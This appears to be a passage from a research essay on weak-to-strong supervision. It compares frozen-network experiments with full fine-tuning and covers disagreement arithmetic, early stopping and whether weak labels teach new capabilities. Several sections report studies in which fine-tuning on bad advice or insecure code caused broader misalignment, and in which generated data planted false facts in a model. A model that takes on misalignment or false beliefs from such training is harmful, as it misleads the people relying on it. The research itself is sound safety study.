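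The size of the gain is much less predictable. Wen and colleagues found that one of their best methods brought no significant gain on a production model. An experiment on a frozen network can show that certain features make a gain possible, but not how large the gain will be for a fine-tuned model.

### Disagreement predicts gain

Since full fine-tuning can fit every weak label and leave no misfit on the training examples, disagreement on new examples is more informative. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one of the two models is right each time they disagree. If they disagree on a share D of the examples, and the student is right in a share q of those disagreements, then

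student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = D × (2q − 1)

If a student disagrees with its weak supervisor on 20% of the examples in a binary task and is right in 75% of those cases, its accuracy is 10 points higher than the supervisor's. If it is right in only 40% of them, its accuracy is 4 points lower. This arithmetic holds however the student is trained. Disagreement therefore predicts gain only if students are right in more than half of their disagreements and that share varies little from one student to the next.

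On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, fine-tuned students nearly always beat their supervisors, so q must usually have been above one half. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether the gain matches the misfit, and measuring q requires correct labels.

### Unpredictable errors wash out

For a fine-tuned student, errors have to be unpredictable from everything the network can learn to compute, not only from its last-layer features. The student also has to see enough examples, or train briefly enough, that it doesn't memorize individual labels. The conclusion held for accuracy when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on randomly flipped labels.

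Accuracy on the task doesn't show whether the wrong labels affected anything else. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the direction linked to morally questionable characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, even though the misalignment score was still zero. The wrong answers were all bad advice or insecure code, so they shared a theme that randomly flipped labels lack, and random errors may well be less harmful. This could be tested by fine-tuning a chat model on randomly flipped labels and then asking it unrelated questions.

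### Early stopping helps

Early stopping works if the student learns the correct part of the labels before the errors, as it does in random-feature networks. A fine-tuned network could learn in a different order, but Burns and colleagues found that early stopping helped there too. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the correct labels peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. For predicting which replies people prefer, the gain was about 5 points.

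The general finding therefore carries over, but most of the benefit on language tasks depended on having correct labels to decide when to stop.

Stopping early may also limit damage to the rest of the model. Awano and Suzuki offer their theorem on preserving other features as a justification for early stopping. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, misalignment grew as training went on, so stopping sooner would have reduced this side effect.

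### Weak supervision adds no new capability

The claim that weak supervision elicits what a network already knows is true of a frozen network only in the sense that the labels can't add features. It holds for full fine-tuning only if training just brings out or reweights what the network already computes. That isn't guaranteed, since Oh and colleagues' student built a new detector from weak labels.

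Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have evidence from a large model, though it concerns single facts rather than capabilities. They took 12 facts that the model knew and created two sets of training data asserting a false version of each. They generated the first set by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and the second by describing a world in which it was true, then removed these instructions before training. After training on the first set, the models asserted the false version, but in many cases a truthfulness probe still rated the true one higher. After training on the second, the probe rated the false version higher for most of the facts. So fine-tuning sometimes changed only what the model said and sometimes changed what it represented as true. The second set also caused less misalignment than the first for 11 of the 12 facts.

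That is learning by any ordinary definition, even though the model learned something false. A frozen network could not have learned it. But the data didn't come from a weak supervisor, and a fact is much simpler than a skill. Running the earlier planted-concept test with the weights unfrozen would show more directly whether weak labels can teach a capability.

### What frozen experiments are good for

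People who work with frozen networks can reply that full fine-tuning changes too many things at once. If a fine-tuned student beats its supervisor, the cause might be the labels, the exposure to the task's text, the learning rate, the stopping time or a change in the features. Freezing the network rules out a change in the features and makes it easy to hold most of the others constant.

Burns and colleagues studied the pattern of the supervisor's errors both with heads on SciQ and with fine-tuned students. It is sensible to look for a possible cause with heads on a frozen network, then unfreeze the weights and check whether it still has the same effect. Some ideas fail this check, as the simpler confidence losses did.

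Researchers who unfreeze a model that people will talk to should also compare its answers to questions unrelated to the training task before and after training. This needn't take long, since Wang and colleagues' main test used only 44 prompts. A frozen model would give the same answers both times, so researchers who have trained only heads would have had no reason to run this test.
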